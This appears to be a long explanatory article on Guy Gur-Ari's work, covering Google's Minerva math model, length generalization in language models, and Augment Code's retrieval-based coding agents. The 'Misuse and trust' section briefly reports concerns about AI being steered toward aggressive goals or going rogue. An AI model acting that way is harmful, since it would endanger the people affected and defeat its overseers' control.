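MATH problems appear on the web, so Minerva might have seen the answers in training. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for this in three ways, using the 62-billion-parameter model:

- They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's answers agreed most, and searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar text. They read the 250 closest matches by hand and found none of the problems.
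- They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy on the new versions showed no clear drop.
- They discarded solutions that closely resembled the official ones and counted the votes again. The scores hardly changed.

Together these checks make it unlikely that copying explains much of the result. But twenty altered problems is a small sample, and the search covered the mathematical web pages but not the general text that Google had first trained PaLM on.

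The team read the model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that about 8 per cent of its correct answers relied on incomplete or wrong reasoning. On the hardest problems, the figure was 30 per cent. The headline scores therefore slightly overstate how often the model solved a problem with sound reasoning.

To see how models improve with size, the researchers also studied 201 problems that the smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion parameters, got wrong and the 62-billion-parameter model got right. The small model had reasoned incorrectly in 82 cases and miscalculated in 70. In 22 it had misunderstood the question, in 16 it had relied on a false fact, and in four it had invented mathematical objects. In one typical error, the problem was to find n if √400 = √81 + √n. The small model squared each term separately, which gave 400 = 81 + n and the answer 319. The larger model took the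 roots first, got 20 = 9 + √n, and correctly answered 121.

### The MATH forecast

Minerva's score came sooner than professional forecasters had expected. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released MATH, commissioned them to predict the best score on it in each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he compared the first predictions with the results. The forecasters had expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022. Minerva's 50.3 per cent came out on 30 June, the day the forecast resolved. They had not expected a score above 50 per cent until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that prediction surprisingly high.

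The predictions came before the scratchpad paper, and before anyone had applied majority voting to step-by-step solutions. Voting alone doesn't account for the surprise, since Minerva's single answers scored 33.6 per cent. The timing explains the surprise better than poor forecasting or the website's limits on how much uncertainty the forecasters could express. Steinhardt had also paid a second group with a good track record to predict the score in 2026, and 50.3 per cent was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

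Models have since surpassed these scores. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8 per cent at the start of 2025. Forecasts of such scores have also become more accurate, at least in one case. On FrontierMath, a much harder test, the median forecast for 2025 was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

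Researchers now also test AI on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists one such benchmark from January 2026, made up of problems that professional mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI was proving dozens of new theorems by the middle of the year.

### Does reasoning need special methods?

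On AI Native Dev, Gur-Ari called Minerva his "eureka moment". He concluded that reasoning doesn't need special treatment, because the same architecture and training that produce a model able to write poetry also produce one that can solve mathematics problems, given enough data and computation. Many researchers had thought that mathematics and code would need other methods, such as neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. Gur-Ari expected his conclusion to hold for code as well, and code became Augment's business.

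Minerva is good evidence for the part about architecture, because the team left PaLM's design unchanged. It is weaker evidence for scale, if that means making models bigger. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8 per cent on MATH, while the smallest Minerva model, with about 8 billion, scored 14.1 per cent because of the data it had trained on. Gur-Ari includes data in what he means by scale, but people had chosen and cleaned this data for the purpose.

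The paper he helped write is also more cautious than his later summary. Lewkowycz and colleagues listed as a limitation that they had no automatic way to check the model's reasoning. They thought a system for solving quantitative problems should combine Minerva's approach with writing code and with formal mathematics, where a computer can verify every step.

### Long addition and forms of intelligence

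Gur-Ari told Modern CTO that Minerva could add numbers of eight or nine digits with "80 something percent accuracy", better than he could do in his head, but that its performance dropped sharply on longer numbers. A child who has learned long addition can add numbers of any length. Gur-Ari thinks the model has a different form of intelligence from humans, neither better nor worse, though some people took this limitation as proof that it was not truly intelligent.

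He remembered the model as slightly weaker than it was. In the paper, it scored over 80 per cent on ten-digit addition and over 20 per cent on 18-digit addition. The prompt contained only a few solved problems with no working shown, and the longest addition among them had five digits.

His explanation, part of which he called "highly speculative", is that people and models develop under different pressures. Animals evolved with few chances to learn and little energy to spare, so they had to learn quickly from a few examples. Developers give models enormous amounts of data and computation, and nothing in training pushes a model to compress what it has learned into a short general method like long addition.

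But the comparison with the child isn't quite fair, because a child does long addition on paper, one column at a time, while Minerva had to give the answer at once. Minerva's task was closer to mental arithmetic, where most people would also get worse as the numbers grew. A better question is whether a model that can write down its steps will learn a method that works for numbers of any length.

Gur-Ari and nine co-authors studied this question in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu et al., 2022). One of their tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A simple method that works for any length is to start with "even", read from left to right and switch the answer at every 1.

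The researchers fine-tuned models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 21 digits. The models were almost perfect at those lengths but failed on longer strings, and model size made little difference. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers fixed the length at 30 digits and trained only on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100 per cent within that range and no better than guessing outside it. The models had apparently learned to count the ones and remember which totals were odd, a method that doesn't work for totals absent from the training data.

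This supports Gur-Ari's claim that ordinary training doesn't lead a model to the general method. It also suggests a cause other than the lack of pressure to be efficient. A transformer processes all the digits of its input in parallel, so counting them together suits its design better than going through them in order.

Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to write down their steps in a scratchpad did not by itself stop them from failing on strings longer than those in training, although the 2021 paper had reported some success with addition. The models made mistakes on these longer strings even in the first few steps, which suggests that they were attending to the wrong digits.

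Leaving the model unchanged and putting a few worked examples in its input worked much better. The researchers turned parity into a story about people flipping a coin, with examples only three or four flips long. A model with 128 billion parameters then tracked the coin through as many as 20 flips, with accuracy far above chance. So the same kind of model that fails to learn the general method through fine-tuning can follow it when given worked examples.

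The model still doesn't follow the method as reliably as a computer program would. When Anil and colleagues combined fine-tuning with worked examples in the input, the model's error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the problems got longer. Even a small error rate adds up over many steps. For example, a model with a 1 per cent error rate per step would get 82 per cent of 20-step problems right but only 37 per cent of 100-step problems. On a second task, tracking the variables in short programs, adding worked examples to the fine-tuned model's input made little difference.

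Later papers report similar results. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), language models trained in the straightforward way still generalize poorly to longer problems, but arithmetic becomes more robust if the model writes the digits of the answer from right to left, as in long addition. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes a scratchpad for parity in which the model works out each line from only the previous line and one digit of the question. With this format, a model can handle strings longer than the 30 digits it trained on.

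The inability to add long numbers therefore looks less like a fixed trait of machine intelligence than Gur-Ari's example implies, since it depends heavily on how people train and prompt the model. His claim that nothing pushes models toward efficient solutions is also a little too strong. Anil and colleagues found that models with the same accuracy on short strings could differ greatly on long ones depending only on the learning rate and the number of examples per step, so these settings affect which solution a model finds. In 2021, Gur-Ari and his coauthors had also suggested encouraging efficiency by rewarding a model for correct answers and increasing the reward when it uses a shorter scratchpad.

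## Augment Code, 2022 to 2026

After Minerva, Gur-Ari expected general language models to succeed at writing code too. In Cerebral Valley's *Augment Code is Your AI Coding Agent for Real-World Codebases*, a late 2025 interview, he recalled that models were just becoming useful in 2022. They still needed few-shot prompting or extra training to produce good results, which left little room for products, but he thought that would soon change.

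Gur-Ari founded Augment Code in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with Igor Ostrovsky, who had been chief architect at the data storage company Pure Storage. Ostrovsky had started working on generative AI in 2021 as engineer in residence at the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and according to Augment Code this work led to the company's founding. Programmers at the time could already buy AI autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code as they type.

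They decided to build for companies with large codebases (a codebase is all the source code behind a product or company). Most professional developers spend their days changing existing code, and Gur-Ari thought a startup could stand out by solving the harder problem of working with large existing codebases. Companies also have a lot of private code and design documents that public models weren't trained on. Augment's typical customer had hundreds of developers and at least a few million lines of code. Gur-Ari said that users building an app from scratch would probably not see much difference between Augment and its competitors.

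In 2024 the company raised $227 million at a $977 million valuation, according to its press release, which Jotup's *Augment Inc. Raises $227 Million at $977 Million Valuation* reproduces. Including an earlier $25 million round led by Sutter Hill, it had raised $252 million.

### Finding the right code

A language model can use a company's private code only if someone trains it on that code or puts the code in its input. In *Code Context is King*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from about spring 2025, Gur-Ari explained why the input is too small to hold a large codebase. A line of code takes about ten tokens, so an input of a million tokens holds about 100,000 lines, which the industry considers a small project. A codebase of five million lines would need an input 50 times as large. If the relevant code is missing, the model has to generate code without information about how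 the company's functions work or which conventions its developers follow.

The alternative to retrieval is to fine-tune a model on each customer's code. Augment compared the two early on, and Gur-Ari said on AI Native Dev that retrieval gave consistently better results. Fine-tuning teaches a model common patterns, such as how a team formats its comments, but doesn't reliably teach it to call a particular function correctly, because the function may appear only a few times and the training only rewards predicting the next token. With retrieval, the company could show the model the function and train it to use what it was shown. Fine-tuning also can't easily keep up with code that changed a minute ago.

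Augment tried two other approaches to understanding a codebase, each a research project of several months, before it settled on retrieval with models trained for the purpose. The system works in three steps:

1. *Indexing.* Augment's software sends the code to the company's servers, where a model converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Pieces with related meanings get similar lists.
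2. *Searching.* At every keystroke or chat message, the system looks for the pieces of code most likely to help.
3. *Generating.* A language model receives those pieces along with the developer's current work and writes the completion or answer.

For a completion to be useful, the search and the generation together have to finish within about 300 milliseconds.

Embeddings help when the searcher doesn't know the exact words to look for. A text search for "data retention" would miss a setting called "purge_after_days", but a search by meaning could find it. Gur-Ari calls this problem the semantic gap, and considers closing it Augment's main advantage over agents that can only read files and search for exact text.

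Completions are harder than chat because the developer hasn't asked a question, so the system must first infer what the developer is trying to write. If the next step is a function call, it might be most useful to retrieve the function's definition or an example of its use, but some examples in an old codebase are obsolete and would mislead the model. Augment therefore combined embeddings with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and let users point the system to particular files.

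Gur-Ari advised others building such systems to retrieve a lot of material, because it is much easier to get the right piece into the top 100 results than into the top five, and newer models are good at ignoring what is irrelevant. Retrieving more makes answers slower and more expensive. He found that the same approach fails with instructions, because models start skipping some when they get too many.

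### A database for every developer's version

Augment also built its own vector database, which stores embeddings and finds similar ones. A company's developers usually work on separate branches, which are slightly different versions of the same code. Each developer needs results from their own branch, including a function written a moment ago, but storing a full index for each developer would be wasteful because most of the files are identical.

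Standard vector databases handle this badly. To save time, many of them group similar embeddings into clusters and search only the most promising ones. Updating the clusters after every edit takes a lot of computation. And if a developer's own files are a small part of the whole, searching only a few clusters may miss them completely.

A shared index also creates a security problem, because some developers work on confidential code. Augment required a developer's software to prove that it holds a copy of a file before the system returns anything from that file. Gur-Ari said the first indexing usually takes seconds or minutes, and that one customer had nearly a million files in a single repository.

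### Open models and developer behavior

Augment did no pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. At Google, Gur-Ari had seen pretraining become almost a standard procedure of collecting data, cleaning it, removing duplicates, and keeping many processors running. He bet that the makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would follow the same procedure and catch up. Even the best open code models were poor at the time, but they improved faster than he had expected.

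The company then trained these models further for its own features. A completion model, for example, has to consider the code on both sides of the cursor and stop at the right point, which Gur-Ari said no off-the-shelf model did well. Augment used other companies' closed models for harder work. In early 2025 its agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude.

One of Augment's training methods was "reinforcement learning from developer behaviors". In a code editor, a company can see what the developer ended up writing, whereas in a chat window it sees the user's question and the model's answer, but not the answer the user wanted. If a developer deletes a new block of code that the model suggested and calls an existing function instead, both versions may work, but the developer's choice shows which one fits the codebase better.

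Each training example consists of an input, a better output and a worse output, and the model learns from the contrast. Companies train chatbots on human preferences in a similar way, but here the preferences come from ordinary work instead of paid raters. The data came from free-tier users who had agreed to this use, not from paying companies. Augment first applied the method to completions. Gur-Ari said it produced a better model but gave no figures.

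He also acknowledged that training on human choices gives a model no obvious way to surpass people, so going further requires a signal that doesn't depend on them. He expected code to be the first field to get past this limit, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works.

### From completions to teams of agents

Augment's first product was code completions. The company then added Next Edit, which suggests changes and deletions away from the cursor, and later a chat feature that answers questions about the codebase. All three ran as plugins inside existing code editors because Gur-Ari didn't want to make developers switch editors.

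Augment introduced its coding agent in 2025. The agent could edit files across a codebase, run commands and tests, and correct its own mistakes. It could also read a ticket describing a problem and prepare a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. In spring 2025 Gur-Ari said he hadn't written a line of code himself in several months. In June he told theCUBE, a technology interview programme, that he guessed agents wrote 80 to 90 per cent of the code at Augment. The agent could still go from ticket to pull request without help only on small, simple tasks.

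Agents also changed the economics, because a single instruction could set off ten or more calls to a language model. Gur-Ari expected usage to grow faster than prices fell. Augment charged $30 or $60 a month, and only for months when a developer used the product. He thought some users could already justify $1,000 a month, but he didn't know what the right pricing model would be.

As agents produced more code, people had to review more of it. Software Engineering Daily's *Scaling AI in Enterprise Codebases with Guy Gur-Ari*, an episode that Augment sponsored, describes code review as the new bottleneck. In December 2025 Augment launched a review agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gur-Ari said that at one customer, Tekion, the average time to merge a change fell from 76 hours to 31. This is Augment's own before-and-after comparison, so other changes at Tekion may explain part of the drop.

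Cosmos, launched in June 2026, was meant for whole teams. In *Augment Code launches Cosmos to bring agentic AI software development to teams* (Dotson, 2026), Vinay Perneti, Augment's vice president of engineering, said that managers were ordering staff to use agents but were unhappy with their teams' total output. Some individuals became much faster, but their agents didn't share knowledge. On Cosmos, agents do most of the work using shared knowledge, while people set priorities, write the specification and make high-risk decisions.

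It is hard to tell how much Augment's technology added to the models it used, because the claims of superiority come from the company and its customers. In January 2025 Gur-Ari called the advantage in retrieval "probably temporary" and said he would be surprised if it still set products apart in a year or two. In December 2025 he still described retrieval as the main thing that set them apart.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran the same 80 programming tasks with the same models in different agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent in its maker's software and 50.0 per cent in an independent alternative. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 and 54.4 per cent respectively. The test did not include Augment and was too small to rule out differences of several points, but it shows that software built around a particular model doesn't necessarily help that model solve more tasks.

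### The sale to Harness

On 8 October 2026 Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing code, announced that it had bought part of Augment. Harness (2026) wrote in the headline of its press release that it "acquires Augment Code", but in the text that it was acquiring "select" assets. These include Cosmos, the Auggie command-line tools and Augment's retrieval system, the Context Engine, according to *Harness acquires Augment Code to bridge software engineering from idea to deployment* (Dotson, 2026). Augment's team was also to join Harness.

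Harness renamed Augment's main product Harness Cosmos Software Factory. It takes engineering work from an idea to finished code, and Harness's existing agents then handle testing, security and release. Ostrovsky, by then Augment's chief technology officer, called the sale the next step toward the company's original goal of bringing AI to all of software development. WeAreDevelopers' *Guy Gur-Ari* listed Gur-Ari as co-founder and chief scientist in 2026, but no published source gives his position after the sale.

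### Misuse and trust

Gur-Ari talked about AI risk in early 2025 on an episode of Modern CTO sponsored by Augment. The host, Joel Beasley, said he was less worried about AI going rogue than about someone building it to pursue an aggressive goal. Gur-Ari agreed that "a bad actor can definitely steer them in those kinds of directions" and called this a risk. He didn't say how likely he thought AI was to go rogue by itself.

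He also discussed whether developers can trust agents. One request can produce hundreds of lines of code, too many to study closely every time. He usually skimmed the code for obvious problems, such as changes in the wrong place, and then relied heavily on tests. But if a program does several things at once, he thought people had to read its code very carefully, because its bugs may appear only when events happen in a particular order, and tests easily miss them.

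Agents can write the tests too, but that makes the tests weaker evidence that the code works. Gur-Ari told theCUBE that agents often write poor tests unless someone guides them, so developers have to supervise the tests too. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, and the tests will still pass. Passing tests also don't show that a program will be easy to change later, which is where Gur-Ari thought agents were weakest.

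### Design choices in large projects

In June 2025 Gur-Ari said that agents often wrote code at the level of a junior engineer and made "really bad decisions" about design and architecture. He compared the developer's new job to that of a tech lead, who leaves the details to others but checks the important decisions.

On 7 August 2025, Gur-Ari told the technology show TBPN that fully autonomous coding works at first but gets much worse once a project reaches the low tens of thousands of lines, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Guy Gur-Ari of Augment Code on GPT-5's careful tool use* (2025). This happens because each poor structural decision makes later work harder. He thought fixing the problem could take at least a year.

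A project at OpenAI has since gone far past that size. *Harness Engineering*, a 2026 article on Martin Fowler's website ("harness" here means the tools and checks around a model, not the company), discusses a team that built a product of more than a million lines in five months without typing any code by hand. This is good evidence that agents can write and maintain a large codebase. Gur-Ari's warning was about agents working without close supervision, and the OpenAI engineers put their effort into building the system that guided and checked their agents, so the project doesn't refute him.

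Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the weakness remained. Perneti said in June that agents were "still not good at making good long-term decisions", although he was selling a product designed around human supervision. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reported a jump in outages caused by AI agents at Amazon's retail business, which now requires a senior engineer to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. That supports close supervision in general, but an ordinary bug can cause an outage as easily as bad design can. Arjmandi's finding that agents solved about half the tasks doesn't settle the question either, because it measures whether a change works, not how well it fits the rest of the code.

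### The demand for programmers

Gur-Ari doesn't expect AI to eliminate programming jobs, and he thinks people who do often assume the world needs a fixed amount of software. On AI Native Dev in January 2025, he pointed out that every new programming language automated some of the chores of the previous one, and developers used the time they saved to build larger and more complex systems. He expected AI to have the same effect, and he thought people would still be needed to steer it and to understand the system when something breaks. He said that fully solving self-driving might change his mind, because it would show that AI can completely take over a complicated real-world task.

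He was less confident a few months later on The Cognitive Revolution. He still expected developers to be needed in the near term, and Augment was still hiring junior ones, but he found it very hard to predict the profession three to six years ahead. He advised choosing a career more closely tied to the physical world, such as robotics or mechanical engineering.

More demand for software means more work for developers only while agents need them, which is the weak point in the optimistic argument. Gur-Ari's own forecasts cast doubt on how long that will last. In June 2025, theCUBE asked him when AI would be able to do the job of a very senior Google engineer, including the design decisions, and he guessed one to two years. If he is right, agents will have taken over much of the steering by mid-2027.

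The evidence from 2026 so far fits his view that companies still need developers, especially experienced ones. Amazon's approval rule adds work for senior engineers, and Cosmos leaves the specification and the riskiest decisions to people. The Pragmatic Engineer also cites a figure of 52 per cent more pull requests from the heaviest AI users than from lighter users, though the heaviest users may have been more productive to begin with. None of this evidence measures employment, however, and a company whose programmers work faster can either build more software, as Gur-Ari expects, or employ fewer programmers.
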